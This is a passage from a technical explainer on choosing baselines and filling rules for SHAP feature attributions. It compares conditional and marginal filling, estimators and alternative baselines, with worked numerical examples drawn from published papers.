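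The same sharing happens between features that the model does use. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, simulate the model $x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$ at the input $(1,1,1)$, again with standard normal features. If all three features are independent, their credits are 1, 2 and 3. If only $x_2$ and $x_3$ are correlated, with correlation $\rho$, their credits become $2 + \rho/2$ and $3 - \rho/2$, and both approach 2.5 as $\rho$ approaches 1.

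### Duplicate features

At $\rho = 1$ the second feature is an exact copy. Janzing and colleagues work through this case in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, using two yes-or-no features that always agree and equal 1 half the time. The model is again $f = x_1$, and conditional filling gives the unused copy

$$\phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}x_1 - \tfrac{1}{4}$$

For someone with the value 1, conditional filling gives each feature 0.25, while marginal filling gives 0.5 to the original and 0 to the copy. With ten identical features, conditional filling would give each one 0.05, since only the first one added changes the prediction. A feature that determines every prediction can therefore get very little credit because the dataset records it ten times.

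Copies can also shift credit to unrelated features, as Kumar and colleagues show in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. Their argument is general, but the product function $f = x_1x_2$ provides a simple example. With two independent yes-or-no features, each equal to 1 with probability 0.5, both get 0.375 at the input $(1,1)$. If a copy of $x_2$ is added as a third feature, the credit for $x_1$ rises to 0.417, while $x_2$ and its copy get 0.167 each, or 0.333 together. The predictions are the same, but $x_1$ now comes after $x_2$ or its copy in two-thirds of the orders instead of half, and it contributes more when $x_2$ is already known.

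Kumar and colleagues point out that if $x_2$ is a sensitive attribute and a harmless-looking column matches it perfectly, two fairness auditors can get different attributions for the same model, depending on whether they count that column as a feature.

### Sparse data

These examples assume the conditional distribution is known. For real data, someone has to estimate it, and estimation can make values coincide even when the features are independent.

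The most direct estimate uses only the rows that match exactly. Sundararajan and Najmi turn it into a short algorithm:

1. Start with all the training rows and average the model's output over them.
2. Take the features in some order. For each one, delete every remaining row that differs from the explained instance on that feature, and average the output over the rows that are left.
3. Credit the feature with the change in the average.
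4. Repeat for every order of the features, or a random sample of orders, and average the credits.

Rows only ever leave, so each new feature makes the comparison group smaller or keeps it the same. Suppose that every value of the explained instance is unique in the data, as is likely with continuous measurements. The first feature then deletes every row except the explained instance itself. The average jumps straight to $f(x)$, and the remaining features have nothing left to change. Each feature comes first equally often, so with $d$ features

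$$\phi_i = \frac{f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]}{d} \quad \text{for every } i$$

Sundararajan and Najmi state this in Remark 3.2. In terms of coincidence, $\pi_S = 1$ for every coalition except the empty one, because the explained instance is the only row left to supply fills. All features therefore get the same credit, including those the model ignores.

Their example has two features, and the model is $y^2$, so it ignores $x$ entirely. The probability $\varepsilon$ is tiny.

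| Probability | x | y | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon$ | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| $(1-\varepsilon)/2$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $(1-\varepsilon)/2$ | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The explained instance is $(5,5)$. The average output is almost exactly 2.5, which leaves 22.5 to divide between the two features. Either feature alone identifies the row, so each gets half, or 11.25.

The same thing happens with real data. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on ten features, including age, sex and body mass index (BMI), from the records of 442 diabetes patients. The model uses only three of the features, but exact matching also gave credit to the other seven. The credits differed between features because some values recur across patients. When the researchers added a tiny amount of noise to the data, all ten features got identical credits.

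They then tried smoothing, which counts a row as a match if it is within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations of the explained value. This made the credits less fragile, but the two widths gave different answers, and the method has no rule for choosing between them. Matching rows also still run out quickly. If a feature is normally distributed, about 8% of rows lie within 0.1 standard deviations of its mean. With roughly 330 training rows and independent features, about 26 rows match on one feature, about two match on two features, and usually only the explained instance matches on three. Widening the range to 0.2 delays this by only about one feature.

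More data would eventually fix the problem, since exact matching gives the correct conditional average as the number of rows goes to infinity. But the credit of 0.45 in the correlated example would remain, because it follows from the definition of conditional filling.

### Estimating the conditional distribution

In an example from the 2022 survey by Chen and colleagues, a person is 5.879 feet tall, and perhaps nobody else in the data has exactly that height. Practical estimators therefore use data from similar people, or fit a model of how the features vary together.

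Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, weight each training row by its distance $D_S$ from the explained instance on the kept features:

$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{D_S^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The distance accounts for each feature's spread and correlations, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. A very large $\sigma$ weights all rows equally, which is the same as marginal filling. A very small $\sigma$ puts most of the weight on a few neighbours, and if the explained instance is a training row, it gets the largest weight and its own values are used as fills. The method worked well when only a few features were kept. In experiments with ten features, the researchers used it for coalitions of up to three features and a fitted distribution for larger ones.

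The simplest distribution to fit is the multivariate Gaussian, a bell curve in several dimensions. It needs only the features' means, standard deviations and correlations. If feature $i$ is the only one that stays, the average fill for a removed feature $j$ is

$$m_j + \rho_{ij}\,\frac{s_j}{s_i}\,(x_i - m_i)$$

where $m$ is a feature's mean, $s$ its standard deviation and $\rho_{ij}$ the correlation between the two. When several features stay, each adds a term of this kind, with weights that allow for the correlations among them. In the two-feature example, the average fill for $x_1$ is just $\rho x_2$. Drawing fills is quick, but a yes-or-no feature can end up with a fill of 0.7 or −0.3, and skewed features get values that never occur.

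A Gaussian copula fixes some of this. It converts each feature to a normal scale by rank, draws fills there with the same formula, and converts them back, so each feature keeps its own distribution. But it still assumes that features depend on each other as Gaussian variables do. Kumar and colleagues mention an engineered feature that is the product of two others, $x_3 = x_1x_2$. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent standard normals, $x_3$ has zero correlation with each of them, although together they determine it exactly. Both Gaussian methods would treat $x_3$ as unrelated to them and fill it at random, producing the same impossible inputs as marginal filling.

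Generative models learn the dependence between features from the data with fewer assumptions. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (Olsen, Glad and colleagues, 2023) describes two that handle numbers and categories together. One grows a decision tree for each coalition and draws fills from the training rows in the same leaf as the explained instance. With 16 features, that takes 65,534 trees. The other is a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reconstruct complete rows from partial ones. A single network covers every coalition. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) had earlier introduced a version of it for SHAP. Training is partly random, so two runs can give different fills. Nobody can check all the conditional distributions that the network has to learn.

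A surrogate model skips the fills altogether. Frye and colleagues hide random features of each training row and train a second model $g$ to predict the original model's output from the rest, by minimizing

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(X) - g(X_S))^2\bigr]$$

The best possible $g(x_S)$ is the conditional average, which is exactly $v(S)$. Unlike the original model, a surrogate also learns to recognize missing values during training. Frye and colleagues mark hidden features with −1, a value that never appears in their data. Olsen and colleagues use 0 and add a flag for each feature, so that the surrogate can tell a measured 0 from a missing one. These markers remove the ambiguity of the all-zeros baseline, but a feature will still contribute little if the kept features predict it.

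The surrogate was more accurate than the generative model on all four of Frye and colleagues' datasets, but each new model being explained needs its own surrogate. An inaccurate surrogate will also distort the attributions, without producing odd-looking inputs that might reveal the problem.

Tree SHAP, a fast version of SHAP for tree models, has a path-dependent mode that approximates the conditional average using the training rows that reached each leaf. Kumar and colleagues note that a tree holds no information about features it never splits on. If a tree uses $x_1$ and ignores an exact copy, the copy gets zero credit, whereas full conditional filling would split the credit evenly between the two.

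The true conditional averages are unknown outside simulations, which is a difficulty for all these estimators. Software rarely shows the resulting uncertainty. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), the package *shapr* offers many conditional estimators but no confidence intervals with proven coverage for the importances it returns.

### The case for realistic inputs

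Supporters of conditional filling see no error in restoring a removed value. They argue that if the kept features already reveal someone's sex, the "sex" column adds no new information, so its contribution to that coalition should be zero. Frye and colleagues describe the resulting credits as measuring how much the model depends on the information in a feature, whether or not the model's formula uses that feature.

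They argue that the formula can mislead. Suppose the other columns determine a person's sex. Anyone can then rewrite the model to compute sex from those columns instead of reading it directly. The rewritten model makes the same prediction for every real person, but marginal filling gives sex no credit.

Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on US census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for changing its output when sex alone changed. The two versions made the same prediction for 98.5% of the data and were equally accurate. Averaged over the dataset, marginal filling attributed nothing to sex in the second version, whereas conditional filling gave similar attributions for both versions.

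Their other argument concerns what the model does with impossible inputs. They built an outlier detector for rows of 20 features, each a noisy reading of the same hidden 0 or 1. In an outlier, the first five readings point to the opposite value from the other 15, so a good explanation should give those five the most credit. Marginal filling failed to do this for a quarter of outliers at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest, because it combines values from rows with different hidden values and so creates new outliers. Conditional filling made far fewer mistakes, but it had the exact conditional distributions, which the researchers knew because they had generated the data.

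An outlier detector is about the most favourable case for conditional filling, because it is designed to detect broken correlations. But unrealistic inputs are a risk for other models too. Kumar and colleagues describe work by Slack and others, who built models that discriminate on real inputs but behave fairly on the spliced inputs that Kernel SHAP generates, so the explanations hide the discrimination.

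### The case for following the model

Janzing and colleagues distinguish a program's inputs from the facts about a person that those inputs record. A person's height and weight are linked, but a user can change one input without changing the other. They therefore treat how an input affects the output as a causal question about the program. The answer is the average output when the kept inputs are set to chosen values and the rest vary as they do in the population, which is what marginal filling computes. This requires no knowledge of what causes what outside the program, so they consider it misguided to try to "improve" SHAP with better conditional estimates.

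Sundararajan and Najmi add that conditional credits can contradict how the model behaves. Their example is $f = 100x + y$, with three equally likely rows, $(1,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Raising $y$ always raises the output. Yet at $x = 1$, the credit for $y$ is about 16.1 when $y = 0$ and −7.9 when $y = 1$. In this data $y = 0$ occurs only with $x = 1$, so knowing that $y = 0$ raises the expected output, because $x$ has a much larger effect than $y$. Someone reading the explanations could easily conclude that $y$ lowers the output.

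They also raise a fairness objection similar to the census example. Conditional filling may give substantial credit to a feature that a model is forbidden to use and doesn't use. Chen, Janizek and colleagues found this in health survey data on 25,535 people. Their linear model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference to predict death within five years. BMI wasn't an input, but when they included it in the explanation, conditional filling gave it credit because it correlates with the features that were. They think this could help reveal that a model depends on a sensitive attribute through its proxies. However, an auditor can't determine from non-zero credit alone whether the model uses the attribute itself or only something related to it.

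Experiments haven't settled the matter, partly because each side measures error against its own definition. Aas and colleagues score methods by their distance from the conditional Shapley values. Janzing and colleagues use linear models and take $\beta_i(x_i - \mathbb{E}[X_i])$ as the truth, which is what marginal filling computes. Unrealistic inputs do no harm in a linear model, because the formula is as meaningful for an impossible combination of feature values as for a real one. The two sides still disagree about linear models, so their dispute can't be only about realism. They also differ over whether a feature should get credit for the information it carries about other features.

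### Matching the rule to the question

Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue that neither rule is right in general. An explanation can be "true to the model" or "true to the data", and the choice depends on what someone wants to know.

Their first example is a bank's model for predicting loan defaults, trained on data from the lender LendingClub. For each applicant, they ranked the features by credit, set up to ten of them to the average, one after another, and recorded how far the predicted risk fell. It fell much faster with the marginal ranking, because conditional filling had given some credit to features that the model barely used, and changing those did not help the applicant. This result is almost guaranteed, since a feature's marginal credit in a linear model is exactly the effect of setting it to its average, but that effect is also what the applicant wants to know.

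In the other example, from biology, the researchers took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Ranking genes by conditional credit found more of the 40, because a dropped gene could still share the credit of the one the model kept. This helps a biologist choosing genes to test, who cares about the disease rather than which of several similar genes a model kept. Marginal filling also shared the credit among correlated genes when the researchers used an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its coefficients over correlated features.

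However, sharing credit among correlated features doesn't rank them reliably. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that if two collinear features play interchangeable roles, their ranking can flip between equally good models, even with conditional SHAP. A difference between the features' effects can make the ranking stable.

Kumar and colleagues are less willing to let the question being asked determine the filling rule, and they call the choice a "catch-22". Marginal filling makes the explanation depend on how the model behaves in regions with no training data. Conditional filling requires a second model of how the features relate and, as the copied feature showed, a decision about which features to include. Chen, Janizek and colleagues reply that both rules are meaningful in the right setting. This answers the objection that there should be only one rule, but anyone explaining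 a nonlinear model still has to accept the difficulties of one or the other.

Some researchers use causal knowledge to decide how related features should share credit. Van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *How important are the genes to explain the outcome*, study 845 patients with colorectal cancer, where genes affect the tumour's stage and both affect survival. Removing the genes from such a model often does little harm, because the stage still carries much of their information about survival. The researchers use conditional filling but average only over the orders in which genes come before stage, so the stage is never used to infer the genes' values before the genes have received their credit. The resulting attributions are called asymmetric Shapley values, and in a simulation they clearly raised the genes' importance.

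The result depends heavily on the assumed causal direction. Consider the model $f = x_1$ at the input $(1,1)$, with a correlation of 0.9 between the features. If $x_1$ causes $x_2$, then $x_1$ always comes first and gets the full credit of 1. If $x_2$ causes $x_1$, then $x_2$ comes first and gets 0.9, leaving 0.1 for $x_1$, the only feature the model uses. Kumar and colleagues consider this sensitivity to prior knowledge a significant limitation, and in most applications nobody knows the causal graph.

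## Baselines built to avoid coinciding values

A fill that equals the original value removes nothing, so some proposals choose fills that differ from it. Others choose the baseline for another purpose, such as comparing a rejected applicant with accepted ones, and several of these make coinciding values more common.

### Dropping the rows that match

The simplest repair keeps the ordinary background set but ignores, for each feature, the rows that share the explained instance's value:

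1. Compute the feature's credit $\phi_i^{(k)}$ against each background row separately.
2. Delete the rows where $b_i^{(k)} = x_i$.
3. Average the credits over the rows that remain.

The deleted rows all had a credit of zero, so deleting them leaves the sum unchanged. Only the number of rows falls, from $n$ to $(1-\pi)n$:

$$\phi_i^{\text{drop}} = \frac{1}{(1-\pi)n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\phi_i^{(k)} = \frac{\phi_i}{1-\pi}$$

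Filling a removed feature only with values that differ from its actual value cancels the $1-\pi$ discount exactly. The attribution then measures how much the feature matters when its value changes, and a feature that the model ignores still gets zero. In the linear model with a common trait worth 10 points and a rare one worth 2, the credits rise from 0.5 and 1.8 to the coefficients, 10 and 2.

The credits no longer sum to the prediction minus the background average. For $f = x_1x_2$ at the input $(1,1)$, with each of the four possible rows once in the background, both features had a credit of 0.375 and a coincidence rate of 0.5. Dropping the matching rows raises each credit to $0.375/0.5 = 0.75$, for a total of 1.5, while the prediction minus the background average is $1 - 0.25 = 0.75$.

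Efficiency fails because the two features now have different background sets. The credit for $x_1$ comes from the rows $(0,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and the credit for $x_2$ comes from $(0,0)$ and $(1,0)$. If both features used the same pair, their credits would add up to 1. The first pair gives 0.75 to $x_1$ and 0.25 to $x_2$, and the second pair gives the reverse. The repair takes the 0.75 from each pair, so the credits add up to 1.5.

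Scaling the credits down restores the total, but here it returns the original 0.375 each. If the prediction equals the background average, scaling sets every credit to zero. Another option is to keep only rows that differ from the explained instance on every feature. That leaves a single background set, so efficiency holds. But with ten independent yes-or-no features that each match half the time, only about one row in a thousand remains, and it has the opposite of the person's value on every feature. The maximum-distance baseline for images is based on the same idea.

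Dropping rows also changes the fills for the other features. In the moving company's data, the only applicant who isn't a man also doesn't lift well, so the new credit for "male" is $0.05/0.1 = 0.5$. Changing only the applicant's gender, and still drawing "lifter" from all ten applicants, would give 0.75. The 0.5 is also based on just one person. When $\pi = 1$, no rows remain and the credit is undefined, which is at least less misleading than a zero.

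Continuous features rarely match exactly, so the rule has almost no effect on them unless someone decides how close counts as a match. Covert and colleagues' objection to LIME also applies, because the fill now depends on the value it should remove.

### Comparing with a different outcome

Someone who has been refused a loan may not care how they differ from the average customer. Albini, Long and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*, compare them instead with similar people whom the model accepted. A counterfactual is a plausible input, close to the explained instance, for which the model makes the opposite decision. Their method, Counterfactual SHAP, uses a set of these as the background:

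1. Rank the training rows by their distance from the applicant, adding up the differences in percentile rank over all features.
2. Keep the 100 nearest rows that the model decides differently.
3. Run ordinary marginal filling with those rows as the background set.
4. Report next to each credit whether the rows' average value is higher or lower than the applicant's, so that the applicant knows which way to move.

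Tests of Counterfactual SHAP used models for home-equity credit, LendingClub loans and wine quality. Simulated users changed their top-ranked features in the suggested direction until the decision flipped. On all three datasets, Counterfactual SHAP led to a smaller change more often than a larger one, compared with each of three ordinary backgrounds. But its users also got directions taken from nearby cases, while the others got one direction per feature for the whole dataset, so some of the advantage may come from the directions rather than the attributions.

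A row with a different prediction can't match the explained instance on every feature, so there is always some credit to share. Nothing guarantees that it differs on any particular feature. The moving company's successful applicant, a man who lifts well, shows what happens:

| Background | Credit to "male" | Credit to "lifter" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten applicants | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
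| All ten, matching rows dropped for each feature | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| The five rejected applicants | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| The four nearest rejected applicants | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Restricting the background to rejected applicants doubles both credits, so their ratio stays the same. Restricting it further to the nearest rejected applicants removes the only woman, and the credit for "male" drops to zero. Closer comparison cases share more values with the explained instance.

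Albini, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations*, work through an example that shows what the zeros mean. There are six yes-or-no features, all equal to 1 in the explained instance. The model outputs 1 if $x_1$ is 1 and, in addition, either $x_2$ is 1 or $x_3$ and $x_4$ both are. The counterfactual sets the first five features to 0 and leaves the sixth at 1. The credits are

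$$\left(\tfrac{7}{12},\ \tfrac{3}{12},\ \tfrac{1}{12},\ \tfrac{1}{12},\ 0,\ 0\right)$$

The first feature gets the most because restoring its original value is necessary to reverse the decision. Features 2 to 4 get less because they can partly substitute for one another. The fifth feature changed but gets zero because the model doesn't use it. The sixth gets zero because it never changed, and would get zero even if every decision depended on it. Anyone who can see both rows can distinguish these two zeros by checking whether the feature's value changed.

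A closer counterfactual that changes only $x_2$ and $x_3$ also flips the decision, and each of these two features gets a credit of $\tfrac{1}{2}$. The first feature gets no credit because $x_1 = 1$ in both cases. This attribution correctly explains why the two cases came out differently, but it is a badly wrong measure of what the model relies on, since the model never outputs 1 without the first feature.

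Albini and colleagues prove that this equal split holds whenever SHAP explains the yes-or-no decision and every change in the counterfactual is needed to flip it. Each of the $c$ changed features then gets exactly $1/c$, so the explanation only lists which features differ. In their experiments on three datasets, trimming the counterfactuals to only the necessary changes altered the feature rankings considerably, with rank correlations between 0.43 and 0.84 for the SHAP-based methods.

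### Rows near the decision boundary

Instead of looking for rows near the applicant, one can look for rows about which the model is undecided. Hentschel (2026), in *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution*, mainly recommends rows whose predictions are close to the model's average prediction. An appendix adapts the idea to the question of why the model said yes rather than no. If the model says yes when its score $s$ is above 0, each training row gets the weight

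$$w_k \propto \exp\left(-\frac{s(b^{(k)})^2}{2h^2}\right)$$

where $h$ sets how far from the boundary a row can be and still count. SHAP software generally takes equally weighted rows, so in practice the user picks the rows with the largest weights. With more than two classes there is a separate boundary for each pair, and explaining why an image is a 5 rather than a 9 needs a different background from explaining why it's a 5 rather than a 4.

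The background consists of the same real cases every time. Hentschel found that two runs with random backgrounds of 100 handwritten-digit images shared, on average, only about 92% of their ten highest-ranked pixels. A fixed selection removes that variation but, as the paper acknowledges, doesn't make the hybrid inputs realistic.

Selecting background rows by their output doesn't prevent coinciding values either. In the earlier example, where the traits are worth 10 and 2 points, suppose the model accepts anyone who scores above 11. The people closest to that boundary score 12, with both traits, or 10, with only the common one. All of them have the common trait, so its attribution for an accepted person falls from 0.5 with the full background to zero, even though nobody can be accepted without it. Selecting rows near the average prediction, which is about 9.7, also gives zero, because the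 nearest rows are the people who score 10.

### One chosen case

Estate agents value a house by comparing it with a similar one that sold recently. *From Abstract to Actionable* applies this idea to SHAP in a method called Pairwise Shapley, which uses a single comparison case as the baseline. The user picks that case with either a general similarity measure or rules from the field, such as choosing a recent sale in the same area.

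In an example from home sales in King County, Washington, the comparison house was 430 square feet larger than the house being explained, and its traffic noise was two levels higher. Being smaller lowered the explained house's predicted price by \$27,000, and being on a quieter street raised it by \$38,000. The reader can check the difference behind each attribution, which isn't possible with an average over hundreds of rows.

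The paper calls features with equal values "dummy pairs" and treats their zero credit as an advantage. A user can deliberately compare two houses in the same city to remove the city from the explanation. Matching features could also save computing time, because if $m$ of the $d$ features match, only $2^{d-m}$ coalitions need to be evaluated instead of $2^d$. When only one feature differs, it gets the whole difference in price, as it should.

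If the comparison house is in the same city, the city gets an attribution of zero, so a reader who wants to know what the city adds to the price needs a comparison house in another city. That is easy to arrange once the reader knows which house the method used, so this zero does less harm than one hidden in a background average. Outliers are harder because an unusual house may have no comparable house.

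The paper also reports that credits from paired comparisons more often match expectations, such as more floor space raising the price. But its test counts a zero credit for equal values as a match, and a single baseline always passes that part of the test. The result therefore can't show that these zeros are better than the credits from other methods.

### Drawing fills from the neighbourhood

Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (2021), in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*, want explanations of how the model behaves near the explained instance. Their Neighbourhood SHAP keeps the ordinary background set but gives more weight to fills that are close to the original values:

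$$v(S) = \frac{\sum_k d_k\, f\bigl(x_S, b^{(k)}_{\bar S}\bigr)}{\sum_k d_k}, \qquad d_k = \exp\left(-\frac{D_k^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $D_k$ is the distance between the removed features' original values and their values in row $k$, and the bandwidth $\sigma$ sets the size of the neighbourhood. A very large $\sigma$ gives ordinary marginal filling.

The difference matters when a model behaves differently near the input being explained than it does overall. Suppose a patient's predicted risk is above the population average but below that of any similar patient. The attributions from ordinary SHAP add up to a positive number, and those from Neighbourhood SHAP to a negative one. Both totals are correct, because the first compares the patient with the whole population and the second with similar patients. Filling removed features with values close to the original also produces fewer impossible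 inputs. In a test on criminal-justice data, using a model built to hide its use of race from SHAP, the deception affected Neighbourhood SHAP less than Kernel SHAP.

But the method works by favouring fills that nearly coincide. Every credit shrinks to zero as $\sigma$ does. For a yes-or-no feature, matching rows keep a weight of 1 while the weight of the others falls to $e^{-1/\sigma^2}$, so the effective coincidence rate rises. The table shows the effect for someone with both traits from the linear model, assuming the traits are independent.

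| Bandwidth $\sigma$ | Credit to the common trait (10 points) | Credit to the rare trait (2 points) |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 0.19 | 1.54 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.28 |

Ghalebikesabi and colleagues warn that the credits have a different scale from ordinary SHAP values, and suggest dividing each set by the sum of its absolute values before comparing them. This doesn't change the ratio between two traits' credits, so at $\sigma = 0.5$ the common trait still gets only about a thirtieth of the rare trait's credit.

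They also recommend plotting the credits over a range of bandwidths, which needs no further runs of the model because only the weights change. These plots help spot the problem. If a feature's credit is large for a wide neighbourhood and vanishes for a narrow one, the feature matters, but not for small changes.

### Neutral baselines

*A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* defines a neutral baseline by the model's output. If a decision depends on whether the prediction is above or below a threshold $\alpha$, an input with prediction $\alpha$ favors neither choice. The paper proves that such a baseline exists for a single-layer network under some conditions, and uses it in place of zeros. The attributions then explain how far the prediction is from the threshold.

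Choosing a neutral baseline, one whose score equals the threshold, fixes the total credit but not how the features share it. Suppose the score is $x_1 + x_2$ and the threshold is 10, so $(5,5)$ and $(2,8)$ are both neutral. For someone at $(5,9)$, the first baseline gives credits of 0 and 4, while the second gives 3 and 1. The first feature gets no credit under the first baseline because the person's value coincides with the baseline value, but it gets most of the credit under the second.

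Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, narrow the choice further. The baseline should lie on the decision boundary, within the range of the data, and as close as possible to the explained instance. Their algorithm finds boundary points by stepping from an input towards random examples of the opposite class, taking smaller steps as the predicted probability approaches one half. The user then picks the point closest to the explained instance.

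One might expect the closest point to share many values with the input, as a similar house does. In a linear model it doesn't. The shortest route to the boundary changes every feature in proportion to its coefficient, so if the input's score is $s$ above the threshold, the credits are

$$\phi_i = s\,\frac{\beta_i^2}{\sum_j \beta_j^2}$$

A feature's value coincides with the baseline only if its coefficient is zero. With coefficients of 10 and 2, the stronger feature gets 96% of the credit and the weaker one 4%, regardless of the person's values or how common they are. Of the proposals that keep efficiency, this one comes closest to solving the problem for linear models.

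The result depends on the features' units. Recording the first feature in units a tenth as large lowers its coefficient from 10 to 1 without changing any prediction, and its share falls from 96% to 20%. The nearest point also usually gives yes-or-no features fractional values. For a decision tree, the nearest point often lies just across one split, so every other feature coincides with its value in the input. Morasso and colleagues tested their guidelines only with integrated gradients on synthetic data, so how the baseline works for SHAP on real tables is unknown.

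### Learned baselines

Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, start from what removing a feature should do to the model. They describe the output as a sum of patterns, each of which needs a certain set of features to be present together, such as the forehead, eyes and beak of a bird. The effect of the pattern for a set $S$ is

$$I_S = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(T)$$

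which is what the whole set adds beyond the effects of its smaller subsets. A feature's Shapley value is the sum of its equal shares in all the patterns that include it. On this view, a good baseline switches off the patterns that contain the removed feature and creates no new ones.

Their example is $f = w(x_1 - 2)(x_2 - 3)$ at the input $(3,4)$. With the baseline $(2,3)$, the function has one pattern, with effect $w$, and each feature gets $w/2$. With the baseline $(1,1)$, it has four effects: $2w$ for the empty set, $-4w$ and $-3w$ for the single features, and $6w$ for the pair. The features then get $-w$ and $0$. A wrong baseline thus turns one pattern with many features into many patterns with fewer features, so the method learns baseline values by minimizing the contributions to small coalitions over the dataset.

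To check the result on images, the researchers masked random parts and measured the strength of the remaining and newly created patterns. The scores, where lower is better, are relative to the original image, after subtracting the level found in white noise.

| Baseline | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.17 | 0.66 |
| Mean | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Blurred image | 0.42 | 0.73 |
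| Conditional filling | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Learned | 0.22 | 0.12 |

The learned values do best on both datasets, but the test used only 20 images from each, and training had minimised a quantity closely related to the one measured. On artificial functions where the researchers could work out the right baseline (again, right by their own criterion), the method found it for about 98% of the features.

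Learning the baseline can fix the blood-sugar case. If only low readings trigger the risk pattern, a normal baseline reading switches it off, and a patient's reading of 0 gets credit for the difference. The criterion helps less when a person's pattern is already off. Suppose a model predicts illness for anyone exposed and unvaccinated, $f = x_1(1 - x_2)$. The baseline that leaves a single pattern is $(0,1)$, unexposed and vaccinated. For someone exposed and vaccinated, the prediction is 0, the same as the baseline's, so both features get zero attribution even though the vaccine is the reason for the low prediction.

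Another weakness of the learning objective is that it favours coinciding values, because it minimises contributions, which are smallest when the baseline equals the data. In a linear model, the loss for one feature is proportional to the sum of $|x_i - b_i|$ over the dataset, which the median minimises. For a trait that 95% of people have, the median is 1. The learned baseline would therefore give all of those people zero for the trait, whereas the full background gives them 5% of the trait's coefficient. Ren and colleagues designed the method for models with strong interactions, and they report errors on functions without such interactions.

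### A marker that no real value can equal

All these baselines consist of ordinary values, so some input can match them. A marker outside the feature's range can't match any input, but it works only if the model has learned what it means. For example, a linear model with a coefficient of 10 on a trait coded 0 or 1 treats a marker of −1 as an ordinary number, so SHAP credits the trait with 20 for people who have it and 10 for people who don't. The marker therefore has to appear in training, as a mask token does for some language models.

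*Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (Hertel, Pütz and colleagues, 2026) introduces SHAPformer, a forecasting model that needs no fill values for removed inputs. SHAPformer is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, and combines its inputs using attention weights, which set how much each one counts. It sets the weight of a removed input to zero, so the input's value never reaches the later layers. During training, each group of inputs has a 50% chance of being hidden in each example, so the model learns to forecast from the inputs that remain. SHAP can then use the model's output for each coalition directly as $v(S)$.

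Hertel and colleagues note that replacing the holiday feature with "not a holiday" wrongly gives every ordinary day an attribution of zero for that feature. SHAPformer can give ordinary days a nonzero attribution. In a late-December forecast of electricity demand, the holiday feature raised the prediction on weekdays. The researchers suggest that the model treats low demand as normal for December and working days as the exception.

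Hiding inputs during training did little harm to accuracy. Compared with a standard transformer, the forecast error was about 1% higher on electricity demand and 8% lower on electricity prices. Training on the demand data took 3.5 hours instead of about 15 minutes, but an explanation took only 0.6 seconds, compared with eight minutes for a standard SHAP method that samples fills. Part of that speedup comes from grouping 2,184 inputs into 13 groups, which leaves 8,192 coalitions to evaluate. Each additional group doubles that number.

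Correlated features still get less credit when hidden features are replaced with a marker the model was trained to treat as missing. The remaining features partly make up for the hidden one in the model's prediction, so the attributions are close to those from conditional filling.

Retraining also changes which model is being explained. Hertel and colleagues argue that SHAPformer's explanations are true to both the model and the data. That is reasonable for SHAPformer itself, but similar accuracy isn't enough to treat those explanations as applying to the standard transformer it could replace. On the demand data, the two models had nearly the same error, but SHAPformer's explanations ranked past demand first, while sampled SHAP values for the standard transformer put more weight on the hour and the day of the week. Both the model and the way of removing features had changed, so the comparison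 can't show which of them caused the difference.

If the original model has to stay in use, a surrogate can accept the marker instead, but its errors are hard to check. Anyone can compare the two models case by case when all features are present, but the original has no output to compare when some are hidden. The surrogate's training loss measures only its average performance.

In hospital records, a missing test result often means that a doctor saw no reason to order the test, so a model can learn to associate a missing result with better health. If SHAP fills removed features with the same marker that the records use for missing results, the model treats a removed result as a sign of good health. For a patient who never had the test, its attribution is zero because the marker matches what is already in the record. Avoiding this requires separate markers for results that don't exist and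 results that SHAP removes, and a model trained on both.

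## Experiments on images, and the tests used to judge them

In images, the credit lost to coinciding values is easy to see. With a black baseline, for example, a black dog's body gets no credit in the explanation. Showing that another baseline does better is harder, because the standard tests also replace pixels with a chosen value, so they can't measure the importance of pixels that already have that value.

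### Dark regions and a black baseline

Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2019), in *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, trained a neural network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The network classified 75.6% of the test pictures correctly. When they explained its predictions with a fast approximation to SHAP, darker regions got low credit with an all-zeros baseline, but dark regions that plausibly mattered did get credit with a random set of 1,000 baselines.

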